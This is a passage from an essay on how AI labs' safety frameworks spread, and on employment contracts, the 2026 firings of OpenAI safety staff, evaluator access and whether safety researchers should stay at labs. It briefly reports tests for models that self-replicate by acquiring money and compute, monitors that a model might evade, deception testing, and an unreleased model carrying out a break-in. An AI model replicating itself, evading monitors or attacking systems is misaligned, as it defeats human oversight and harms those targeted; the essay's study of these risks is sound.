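Nobody seems to have brought the framework to OpenAI from another lab. Verdict reported that Aleksander Madry, who led the new Preparedness team, had come from MIT. But OpenAI's staff had clearly read the earlier work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) acknowledges other organizations for publishing "Responsible Scaling Policies", and links that phrase to ARC Evals' outline, not to Anthropic's policy. ARC Evals may also have helped OpenAI directly. OpenAI had invited it to test GPT-4 before release, and Barnes says her group encouraged several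 labs to write such policies and helped them manage the work.

OpenAI also borrowed an unusual term from ARC Evals, which studied whether a model could acquire money and computers, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles. ARC Evals called this "autonomous replication and adaptation", and OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*, the announcement of Madry's team, lists that exact phrase among the dangers to track. Google DeepMind's framework, published five months after OpenAI's, has a similar threshold for a model that can rent hardware and run extra copies of itself on it, according to the forum post *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious*.

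Testing for self-replication is odd enough that three labs are unlikely to have thought of it independently, so the shared detail is good evidence that they drew on the same work. It doesn't show whether they learned of that work from a person, a document or an official, because the term was already public and, by September 2023, a number of companies had promised the White House that they would test for self-replication.

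The numbers in the policies differ more than the ideas. OpenAI promised to repeat its tests whenever a model's effective computing power more than doubled. Albergotti (2024) reported in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* that DeepMind would do so after a sixfold increase in training compute or three months of fine-tuning. Amodei told the summit that available computing power was growing eightfold a year. At that rate, it would double about every four months but take about ten months to grow sixfold. If DeepMind had hired someone to recreate OpenAI's procedure, the two schedules would probably be more alike.

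DeepMind published its framework on May 17, 2024, days before the next AI summit, in Seoul. None of the three people who wrote the announcement, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), had come from OpenAI, Anthropic or METR. Anca Dragan had been a professor at Berkeley, and Allan Dafoe had studied AI governance at Oxford. The post *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* includes a hopeful guess that the company had rushed out a short document to meet the summit and would add detail later.

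For both labs, the summits can explain the timing, and ARC Evals' work can explain much of the content. Competition with Anthropic probably mattered too, since neither lab would have wanted to arrive at a safety summit with less to present than Anthropic. It's unclear from the public record how much competition mattered.

### From Seoul to the law

In Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and four more joined later. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) noted that only four companies had published one by October 2024: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic, a small start-up that makes coding models. By early 2025, twelve had. About one framework had appeared every few months until governments set a deadline, and then eight companies produced one within a few months. Staff are very unlikely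 to have carried the practice to eight companies at once.

Not every signatory met the deadline. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows six that have published no framework, including Mistral, the Chinese companies Zhipu and Minimax, and Inflection, Mustafa Suleyman's former company. Inflection had described its scaling policy for the British summit in 2023, but most of its staff left for Microsoft the following March. Microsoft has since published a framework. The staff may have taken the practice with them. But Inflection also had less need for a framework once it stopped trying to build the most powerful models, and Microsoft had itself promised in Seoul to publish one.

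Two sets of rules then made frameworks more than a promise. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is one way for companies to show that they comply with its AI Act. Companies that sign it must give the EU's AI Office a framework with measurable levels of risk, at least one of which the model hasn't yet reached. California's law, passed that September, backs its requirement to publish and follow a framework with fines of up to $1 million per violation, although it is unclear what would count as one. (A company that can face fines for breaking its own rules also has a reason to keep them vague.)

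METR also influenced this stage by publishing a template, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), that any company can copy freely. The template draws mainly on the European code and partly on METR's own survey of existing frameworks. The idea behind it started in Barnes's group and passed through the labs and European regulators before METR offered it back to companies.

Once a law requires a practice, finding it at two labs is no longer evidence that anyone carried it from one to the other. A company that sells a large model in California needs a safety framework whether or not its head of safety came from Anthropic. Staff who move between labs can still affect how good the framework is and whether colleagues take it seriously.

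### Anthropic's argument from example

Anthropic said in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British summit, that it would like all frontier developers to adopt a policy like its own. Amodei called Anthropic's policy a prototype for regulation and hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies and countries improve on each other's ideas.

The argument is that a lab at the frontier can do things for safety that an outside critic can't. When one company tests its models for dangerous abilities and stays in business, its competitors can't easily claim that this is impractical. Customers and officials start asking why they don't do the same, and lawmakers have a working example to copy. If this is right, safety norms can spread between labs without any staff moving, and a safety-minded researcher may do more good by helping one lab set an example than by moving to a less careful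 one to reform it.

Anthropic (2026) reviewed the results in February and considered this part of the plan a success. OpenAI and DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" (three for OpenAI, eight for DeepMind), and laws had followed in California, New York and Europe. Some companies had also built filters like the ones Anthropic switched on in May 2025 to block questions about biological weapons. The filters are better evidence than the frameworks, because they cost money to build and run, whereas a company can publish a framework and change nothing else. However, OpenAI first rated a model High for biological risk two months after Anthropic's filters went live, so it may have been responding to a similar level of danger in its own models rather than following Anthropic.

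Anthropic was less pleased with another part of the plan. It had expected that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the tests were often inconclusive. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer call the risk low, but the results didn't prove that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time it ended.

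It is also hard to say how much Anthropic's example contributed to the success. METR was already talking to other labs, and the British government asked all of them for a policy within weeks of Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI might well have written a framework in 2023 even if Anthropic had never existed. Anthropic has an interest in the view that its example mattered, since its case for building dangerous models rests partly on its influence over other labs.

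One lab's example can also make other labs less careful. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, argues that Anthropic was right to be honest about promises it wouldn't keep. But it warns that competitors could use the 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

### Form without substance

The main objection is that labs copied the policy's format but left out the parts that would restrain them. Barnes noticed this in 2024. She liked that Anthropic had stated clearly when it would stop, whereas OpenAI's security section seemed to her to promise good security without promising to stop if that security wasn't good enough. She had helped with Anthropic's policy and knew it best, so she wasn't a neutral judge. The post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* approved of the framework's structure but argued that its danger levels were far too high, so that a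 model might be able to kill everyone without reaching Critical in any category.

Vague wording was a problem at Anthropic too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* pointed out that Anthropic's policy based level 3 on a "substantial" increase in risk without defining the word. The Federation still thought both companies had made promises demanding enough to show they were serious, such as Anthropic's promise to pause and OpenAI's promise to test versions of its models trained to be more dangerous.

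METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), which METR updated in December 2025, allows a rough check across all twelve companies:

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on how people use a model | 12 of 12 |
| Some form of accountability | 12 of 12 |
| A plan for updating the policy | 12 of 12 |
| Protection against theft of the weights | 11 of 12 |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 of 12 |
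| A schedule for tests | 9 of 12 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 of 12 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 of 12 |

Every company promises to have safeguards and to update its policy, which commits it to very little. A third of them set no conditions for halting development, which could be the most expensive promise to keep. Three have no thresholds, although the frameworks depend on them. One of the three is Cohere, whose framework concentrates on harms such as malware and discrimination. That may be reasonable for a company that mostly sells modest models to businesses, and the Federation argued that only developers of the most powerful models need this kind of policy. If so, Cohere's presence on the list is weak evidence of how far the idea has spread.

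*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is a more detailed test. It scores the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, gave a score, supporting quotations and reasons for each company on each criterion. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

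Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. Suppose there are only two criteria, with equal weight. Lab A scores 80% and 10%, and Lab B scores 20% and 60%. Their averages are 45% and 40%, but a lab that copied the better answer each time would get (80 + 60) / 2 = 70%. For the real companies the ceiling was 54%:

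| Area | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% | 55 points |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% | 33 points |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | 31 points |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% | 22 points |

The labs do not seem to have copied the substance of each other's policies. If they had, the leading companies would score close to the maximum, but even the best policy is 20 points below it. The gap is widest in governance, which should be the easiest area to copy because a company can appoint a risk officer without solving any scientific problem. Yet only Anthropic described such a post in detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. A risk officer or internal auditor would have the standing to object to a launch. Most companies also used phrases such as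 "may consider" for important steps like pausing development.

The scores have limits. The benchmark is demanding for such a young industry, and one of its creators, Siméon Campos, is also an author of the study. Scoring takes judgment, and Stelling and colleagues measured whether a commitment is written down, not whether staff keep it. OpenAI's slowdown of Astra in August 2026 was stricter than many readers of its framework would have predicted, and a company with a better document could behave worse. A low score is weak evidence about a lab's norms, but good evidence that the written policies spread without most of the provisions that would let outsiders hold a lab to its commitments.

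METR's early decision to let each lab set its own red lines probably helped the frameworks spread but also weakened their substance. Companies as different as Google and Magic could accept the idea because it left the difficult choices to them, and many then made those choices in their own favor. A uniform standard might have had more substance but far fewer adopters.

### Influence from outside the labs

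The spread of frameworks is probably the clearest success of people who left a lab over the past few years. Barnes and Christiano went to a nonprofit rather than another lab, and within about two years their idea was in the written policies of most of the world's leading labs. Barnes estimated in 2024 that policy work took up around 10% of METR's effort, most of it by Chris Painter. Jan Leike and Dylan Scandinaro each joined another lab, and it is hard to point to a rule that either of them changed there.

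An evaluator has some advantages over a new employee. Competing labs can all take its advice without appearing to follow a rival, and OpenAI's link to ARC Evals rather than Anthropic may be a small example of this. Its staff can compare how several labs handle the same problem, and can talk to officials without representing a company that the rules would affect. Government institutes share most of these advantages. Christiano became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024, and Geoffrey Irving's position in Britain also lets him deal with several labs at once.

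However, people notice METR's idea because it succeeded. Other former lab staff have spent years at nonprofits on proposals that no company adopted, and METR's own plan for a common standard failed. Barnes and Christiano also benefited from having friends at the labs and from a government looking for a policy to promote just as theirs was ready.

METR also had very little power over what labs did with its advice. Barnes said in 2024 that no lab had to give METR access to its models, that METR usually worked under confidentiality agreements, and that it needed a lab's permission to publish its findings. She warned people not to assume that METR was making sure the labs behaved. Its staff could persuade a lab to commit in writing to pausing, but they had no say in whether executives later decided to pause.

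## Contracts and confidentiality that limit what staff can carry

METR's staff sign confidentiality agreements to get access to a lab's models, as do the lab's own employees. These agreements, together with trade secret law, limit how much of a safety practice someone can reproduce at their next employer. They have less effect on norms, because companies don't own the expectations their staff have of one another.

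### What belongs to the employee

Suppose a researcher at Lab A tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, then joins Lab B. The researcher can still use the skill and judgment gained at Lab A, and can tell new colleagues that it's reckless to launch a model before its test results are in. But Lab A owns its test questions, internal documents and unreleased results, and can sue if the researcher takes them.

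Knowledge that the researcher carries only in memory is harder to classify. In American law, a trade secret is roughly information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. A cutoff score can qualify even if the researcher never wrote it down. In California, knowledge of what doesn't work can qualify too. Labs hire experienced people partly because those people know which approaches failed, but a newcomer who is cautious about sharing that knowledge may have to watch a team repeat an old mistake.

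Employment contracts can add four kinds of restriction:

| Term | What it forbids | Likely effect on safety norms |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Revealing the employer's private information | Blocks tests and results more than attitudes |
| Non-compete | Working for a rival for a set period | Delays the move |
| Non-solicitation | Recruiting former colleagues | Makes it harder to rebuild a like-minded team |
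| Non-disparagement | Criticizing the employer | Keeps people from explaining what went wrong there |

Anthropic's founders accepted something close to non-solicitation when they promised not to hire any more OpenAI staff for a year.

### Non-competes in California and Britain

California has refused to enforce almost all non-competes since 1872, and since 2024 its ban has explicitly covered contracts signed elsewhere. Jan Leike could therefore leave OpenAI and join Anthropic in the same month. Companies there can still sue over trade secrets. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of copying confidential files before he took a job at OpenAI.

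Google DeepMind employs many of its researchers in London, where courts will enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than necessary to protect a legitimate business interest. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind's terms typically kept researchers working on its Gemini models from joining a competitor for six months, and some senior staff for a year. Some drew their salaries during that time. Google said it used non-competes selectively. In 2023 the British government proposed limiting non-competes to three months, but it lost power before making the limit law.

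Non-competes reduce movement between employers. Michigan began enforcing them in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an old law. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found in 2009 that inventors in Michigan became less likely to change employers after the repeal, relative to inventors in states that still didn't enforce non-competes. The effect was larger for inventors with narrow specialties, and many safety researchers have narrow specialties too. Low turnover at DeepMind's London office may therefore reflect contracts as well as loyalty.

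A one-year noncompete probably slows the spread of technical knowledge more than the spread of norms, because what a researcher knows about an unreleased model may be useless after 12 months, while a belief in testing models before launch doesn't go out of date. The noncompete may also make a government institute or a nonprofit evaluator more attractive to departing staff, since neither sells a rival model.

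### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used a different restriction. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that the company's exit agreement banned departing staff from criticizing it for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many people this was probably worth millions of dollars.

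The termination papers gave people 60 days to sign a release of legal claims if they wanted to keep their equity, and the release contained the promise not to criticize. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

Sam Altman apologized and said he hadn't known about the threat to equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox then obtained company documents that both men had signed, which made it harder to believe they hadn't known. OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had never canceled anyone's vested equity and never would, and that it wouldn't enforce the non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms. It also dropped non-disparagement from its standard exit papers.

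These agreements could have stopped a useful kind of influence. A founder or new hire can improve a lab by explaining what went wrong at the last one, but someone bound by OpenAI's terms risked their savings by doing so, even in private. The agreements also make the historical record less reliable. If someone left OpenAI between 2019 and 2024 and said only kind things about it, they may have meant them, or they may have signed. (Not everyone had to. Geoffrey Irving, who left for DeepMind in 2019, reportedly never received such an agreement.)

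### What the labs allowed by 2026

In June 2024 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter objecting that broad confidentiality agreements still kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). In the letter, which VentureBeat printed in full, they asked labs to drop non-disparagement terms that cover risks and to create a way to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked labs not to punish staff who made confidential information about risks public if that process failed. They accepted that labs could otherwise protect their trade secrets.

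The labs met some of these demands. OpenAI has published a policy that bans retaliation and confirms that staff may report to government agencies, and it has run an anonymous line for concerns since April 2024. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses, and promised that such clauses wouldn't stop anyone from raising safety concerns. It later published a policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, compared the labs and judged OpenAI's public policy the most complete. At the time, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published one.

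Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has barred developers from punishing staff who work on serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company.

By 2026, someone who left OpenAI or Anthropic could criticize it fairly freely, and current staff could alert officials to a grave danger. But these protections mostly don't address an employee who discusses unpublished work with a nonprofit evaluator or a researcher at another lab. Safety staff have such discussions more often than they report emergencies, and the discussions are one of the main ways a professional norm could spread.

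### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI fired three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the same week David Robinson resigned. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) noted reports that some of it may have gone to an outside safety organization.

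Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently, according to Forlini's (2026) *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Wang was a program manager who had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its rules on handling information. It didn't link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes an October 9 statement in which the company said it had acted after "a thorough investigation". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company also denied the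 firings were about "safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has given no specifics, so nobody outside the company can check the accusation. There can be good reasons for withholding them, including the employees' privacy and the risk of revealing the same information again.

The three gave their side in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Their accounts differ:

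- **Korbak** says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. Talking to METR was his job. The letter says the company was still developing its policies for the investigation while he worked on it, and that he tried to follow them as they stood.
- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' written reasoning readable enough for people to monitor. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything, kept his managers informed, and coordinated with board members and top executives.
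- **Wang** says the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had permission to use the account for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department didn't. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

Wang's explanation doesn't involve an outside group, so the dismissals may not have a single cause. All three deny leaking information about the design of OpenAI's Astra model to the news site *The Information*. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests, but no public document proves this.

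Both sides could be telling the truth as they see it. A company's written rule on confidential information can be stricter than what colleagues and managers accept in practice. Staff then learn to follow the looser norm and find themselves in breach if the company suddenly enforces the written rule. Korbak and colleagues describe something like this when they say they acted within "the working norms of the time". To settle this, outsiders would need to know what the three shared, what the policy said that week, and whether a manager approved.

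An earlier dismissal makes it less likely that the norm changed only in 2026. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, in April 2024. The main official reason was that he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers about six months earlier. Aschenbrenner says such exchanges were normal at OpenAI. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, also recounts his claim that OpenAI had formally warned him for sending the board a memo about weak security, and later told him that the memo was why it fired him instead of warning him again. OpenAI has denied that the concerns he raised led to his dismissal. If Aschenbrenner is right that such exchanges were normal, OpenAI's staff already had a norm of consulting outsiders in 2024, and the company was already willing to punish someone for following it.

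The three researchers may also have brought from their earlier work an expectation that safety researchers share what they learn, whoever employs them. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and was a nonprofit when he joined. Before joining OpenAI, they and other researchers from across the industry had started a position paper on monitoring models' reasoning.

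However, these staff say that OpenAI already had this expectation, so their case doesn't meet the condition that the destination lacked the norm. Selection is a better explanation, since a lab that encouraged wide contacts would attract people who had them, and OpenAI presumably hired these staff partly for their contacts. Nobody has publicly accused them of giving information to a former employer.

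Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may change what OpenAI's remaining staff consider safe to do. Korbak and colleagues say their former coworkers are now afraid to speak, and they asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. A researcher who can't tell what is allowed will probably avoid anything that might not be. Curi, too, saw the firings as a sign that OpenAI would tolerate only limited dissent.

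### Whether safety methods should be trade secrets

Trade secret law does not distinguish between methods that make a model more capable and methods that make it safer. Critics think safety methods should be treated differently because everyone benefits when the least careful lab improves. If one lab finds a reliable way to detect deception and keeps it private, its competitors must spend months rediscovering it, and meanwhile they release models without it.

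Research on industrial disasters gives this argument some support. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that before disasters such as the Challenger explosion, some people knew about the danger, but organizations failed to act on it. They list concealed risks and poor communication among the conditions. Boeing, for instance, persuaded regulators to accept a new system on its 737 MAX by pointing to the system's record in a military tanker, but didn't tell pilots about important differences, and a series of fatal accidents followed. These failures were mostly within organizations, or between them and regulators or users, so they are only an analogy for secrecy between rival labs. Kroll and colleagues also recommend habits that no company could plausibly claim as proprietary, such as rewarding staff who always look for problems.

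Companies may have other motives for secrecy. In 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what researchers could publish about the risks of AGI.

One argument for secrecy is that it often protects the safety work itself. If test questions leak into training data, a model can pass by remembering the answers. A detailed description of a monitor could help someone build a model that evades it. Tests of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may contain information that would help an attacker. Safety staff also see the designs and weights of unreleased models, which foreign intelligence services would like to steal. Aschenbrenner's memo to the board was about that threat, so the same person can want more openness with safety researchers and tighter security against spies.

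Sometimes a lab can't separate the two kinds of information. If it warns that a new design makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, it also reveals something about the design to competitors. Korbak and colleagues say that the leak about Astra harmed their effort to get companies to agree on limits. But the security argument doesn't justify keeping everything private. A lab can explain how it decides that a test is reliable, or what it does when results are late, without publishing the test's questions.

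### Terms for outside assessors

OpenAI has since tried to draw this line for outside evaluators. In September 2026 Altman promised them the same kind of access as employees, following a similar pledge by Anthropic. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also published principles for their work that month, including time for a lab to fix problems before evaluators publish them. On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. So the dismissals didn't end its work with METR, which the three researchers had feared would happen.

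They had also feared that evaluators would get much less access, and that fear looks better founded. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, will have staff at OpenAI for six weeks from early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says their access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce isn't taking payment, and it can tell the public if redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

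Apollo accepted a rule that applies to unwritten knowledge. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The rule guards against gossip and misunderstandings, but colleagues' expectations of each other come out mainly in conversation, and a company is unlikely to formally confirm that its staff feel pressure to skip tests. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes cool-off periods, so some restrictions on movement now extend to evaluators.

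NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the program falls far short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz shares that view, but he welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily and the evaluators are credible.

The most restrictive term may be the one on unreleased models. Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish its findings. An unreleased model carried out most of the July break-in. If Transluce found a similar problem in such a model, it could report it to OpenAI and the board's Safety and Security Committee, but not to other labs that might be about to make the same mistake.

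## Whether safety-minded staff should stay, move or leave

People who leave a lab for an outside evaluator gain independence but lose access. That trade-off is part of a wider dispute about where people who worry about AI should work. The dispute became much more public after four researchers left Anthropic or Google DeepMind within a few weeks in late summer 2026 and explained why.

The fullest case for working inside a lab comes from Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. Carlsmith, a philosopher, had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. He was moving to Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Without its many qualifications, his argument has three premises:

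- One person can change what a lab does.
- What that lab does affects how well the arrival of powerful AI goes.
- The person's work helps safety more than it helps the race to build stronger models.

Carlsmith thinks the technology the labs are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, that no company has an adequate plan for superintelligence, and that a wiser world wouldn't let any of them build it yet. The only viable excuse for trying, in his view, is that someone else will do it anyway. The people who left agree with most of this but disagree with him about whether someone who believes it can do enough good from inside a lab.

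### What one person can change

Carlsmith's claim to influence was fairly modest because it concerned a specific job, working on Claude's written principles. Few people do that work, and he had spent years thinking about the questions involved. He acknowledged that it might not matter much, since the worst danger probably comes from an AI that ignores its instructions. But the job could be worth doing even if he didn't change Anthropic's culture.

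Changing a lab's norms is harder, and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, doubts that safety staff are managing it. In an October 2026 appeal to lab employees, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, he accepts that insiders have information and resources that the public lacks. But he argues that their efforts aren't slowing the race enough, partly because safety can conflict with a company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

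In an interview after he resigned from Anthropic, Jacob Coxon described "almost resignation" among his colleagues (Booth, 2026, *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*). He said they had accepted the race and concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible, even if they thought everything might spiral out of control. If he is right, these people have a safety norm, but it covers only each person's own work, so they can stay silent about the pace of the whole company without breaking it.

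Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a team that built research infrastructure, and quit about three months before publishing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* in November 2026. He thinks most of his colleagues are sincere altruists, and that this is part of the problem. If Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead looks like a moral duty, and compromises on safety become easier to justify. He was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that might make the company fall behind.

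According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making models more capable. It then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually saw progress toward self-improving AI as desirable. The compromises he lists include dropping the pledge to pause and reversing a decision to stop offering "zero data retention", an arrangement under which an AI company keeps no copy of what its customers send.

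Zarkesh also thinks the belief is hard for Anthropic's staff to question. Anthropic justifies racing by distrusting its competitors, so anyone there who starts to think better of OpenAI also has to wonder whether their own work does harm, which is painful for people who took the job to help the world. Zarkesh writes that he didn't see how much this had affected his own reasoning until he left. Bengio says something similar about the decades in which he played down the risks of his own research.

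People who join a lab to change it run a serious risk that the lab will change them first. Carlsmith saw this risk, and he had published his main views before he joined, planned to keep talking to people who disagreed with him, and promised to leave if he decided he had made a mistake. He also negotiated the right to publish without the company's approval on most subjects, except his own work there. These precautions are sensible, but they depend partly on his noticing that his judgment has shifted, which Zarkesh says he failed to do.

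Money could add to the bias. An employee who holds shares may lose a lot of money if the company delays a product for safety reasons. Carlsmith planned to accept Anthropic's shares, at least at first, and acknowledged the risk. Coxon told Mills (2026, *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still has shares in OpenAI.

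Anthropic's view of its rivals could be both convenient and correct, and the founders' distrust of OpenAI goes back to real quarrels. People who quit and people who stay also each have a reason to believe they chose well. Still, Coxon, who came to Anthropic from OpenAI, partly supports Zarkesh's account. He told Mills that his new colleagues sometimes showed "excessive paranoia of OpenAI" and of China, which could help them justify pressing on.

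Staff who can't change a lab may still be useful as witnesses. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that two senior Anthropic researchers publicly supported parts of Coxon's account after he resigned. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Critics couldn't dismiss them as outsiders or as former employees with a grievance. Staff who stay can also record warnings that managers ignored, which investigators may need later.

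### What one lab can change

Suppose a safety researcher does manage to make a lab more careful. The effort matters only if the lab's conduct makes a difference.

Carlsmith thinks a company with the most advanced models can help safety in ways that others can't. It can study how those models misbehave and publish the results, show other developers what good practice looks like, and support regulation or a pause with unusual credibility. He judges that in Anthropic's case these benefits probably outweigh the harm it does by intensifying the race, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He feels worse about the future when he imagines the industry without Anthropic, but notes that this comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

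He is wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would cripple its business. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team for METR, argues more generally that competition pushes every lab to spend too little on safety, because falling behind would hurt it too much. He thinks Anthropic was partly lucky to have had no incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack. If he's right, competition limits how much a lab's own staff can improve its conduct.

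Benton therefore wants to change the conditions all the labs face by requiring them to report near misses, meet minimum safety standards and submit to independent checks. He believes the technical tools for holding AI progress to its current pace could be built, but that companies lack the legal protection to use them together, since an agreement to limit their pace could violate antitrust law. They also lack political support, and he doubts the public will provide it while only the companies can see what is happening at the frontier. He went to METR partly to show that independent checks are possible.

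Josh Engels worked on Google DeepMind's AGI safety team and had offers from both Anthropic and OpenAI. He chose METR instead, although he had enjoyed his work at DeepMind, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *谷歌研究员离职警告：AI风险太高，我们可能没时间了* (2026). He planned to study why alignment fails, whether current safeguards are good enough, and whether the industry can solve the problem at all. A company may not be the best place to study that last question, since its staff would be judging their own employer's prospects. Bilal Chughtai also left DeepMind around this time, worried that AI progress was outpacing alignment research, according to Kanchwala's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (2026).

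The Straits Times reports that Coxon moved to Anthropic because he considered it more cautious. After working on pretraining at both companies, he wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first". He saw a real difference in what the two groups believed, but much less difference in where their companies were heading. His account is a reason to doubt that hiring people who understand the danger will make a lab safer.

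His evidence is limited because he spent only four months at Anthropic and told Mills that he hadn't seen it compromise safety to beat a competitor. He was predicting that the pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, defends the opposite view. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he rejected the common idea that every developer wishes it could slow down and races only because the others do. If some developers would race regardless, one lab achieves little by stopping alone, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its pause pledge. Carlsmith adds that such developers wouldn't stop just because a careful lab did. He thinks a time could still come when Anthropic should drop out of the race anyway, but he isn't confident that it would.

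Zarkesh is more hopeful about the competitors. He points out that OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity losses, a measure of prediction error that shows how fast a lab's basic training is improving. Labs usually keep these figures private. He calls the disclosure an olive branch because it could help the companies agree on a common pace, and because OpenAI made it with no promise that anyone would reciprocate. He admits that a limit based on this measure might also suit OpenAI commercially.

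He also challenges the idea that Anthropic can improve the industry by setting an example, arguing that this is hard to do after alienating the people you hoped to influence (IT之家, *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, 2026). The spread of safety frameworks counts against this, since OpenAI published one within three months of Anthropic despite the founders' quarrel. But OpenAI could copy a document without trusting Anthropic, whereas an agreement to slow down would require each company to believe that the other was keeping its word.

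### Safety work and help to the race

Whether a person does more for safety than for the AI race depends heavily on their job. Benton and Engels did safety research. Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable whatever the researcher believes, and Zarkesh started out training models to use computers. People in jobs like Coxon's and Zarkesh's have the weakest case for staying, unless they use their position to push for caution.

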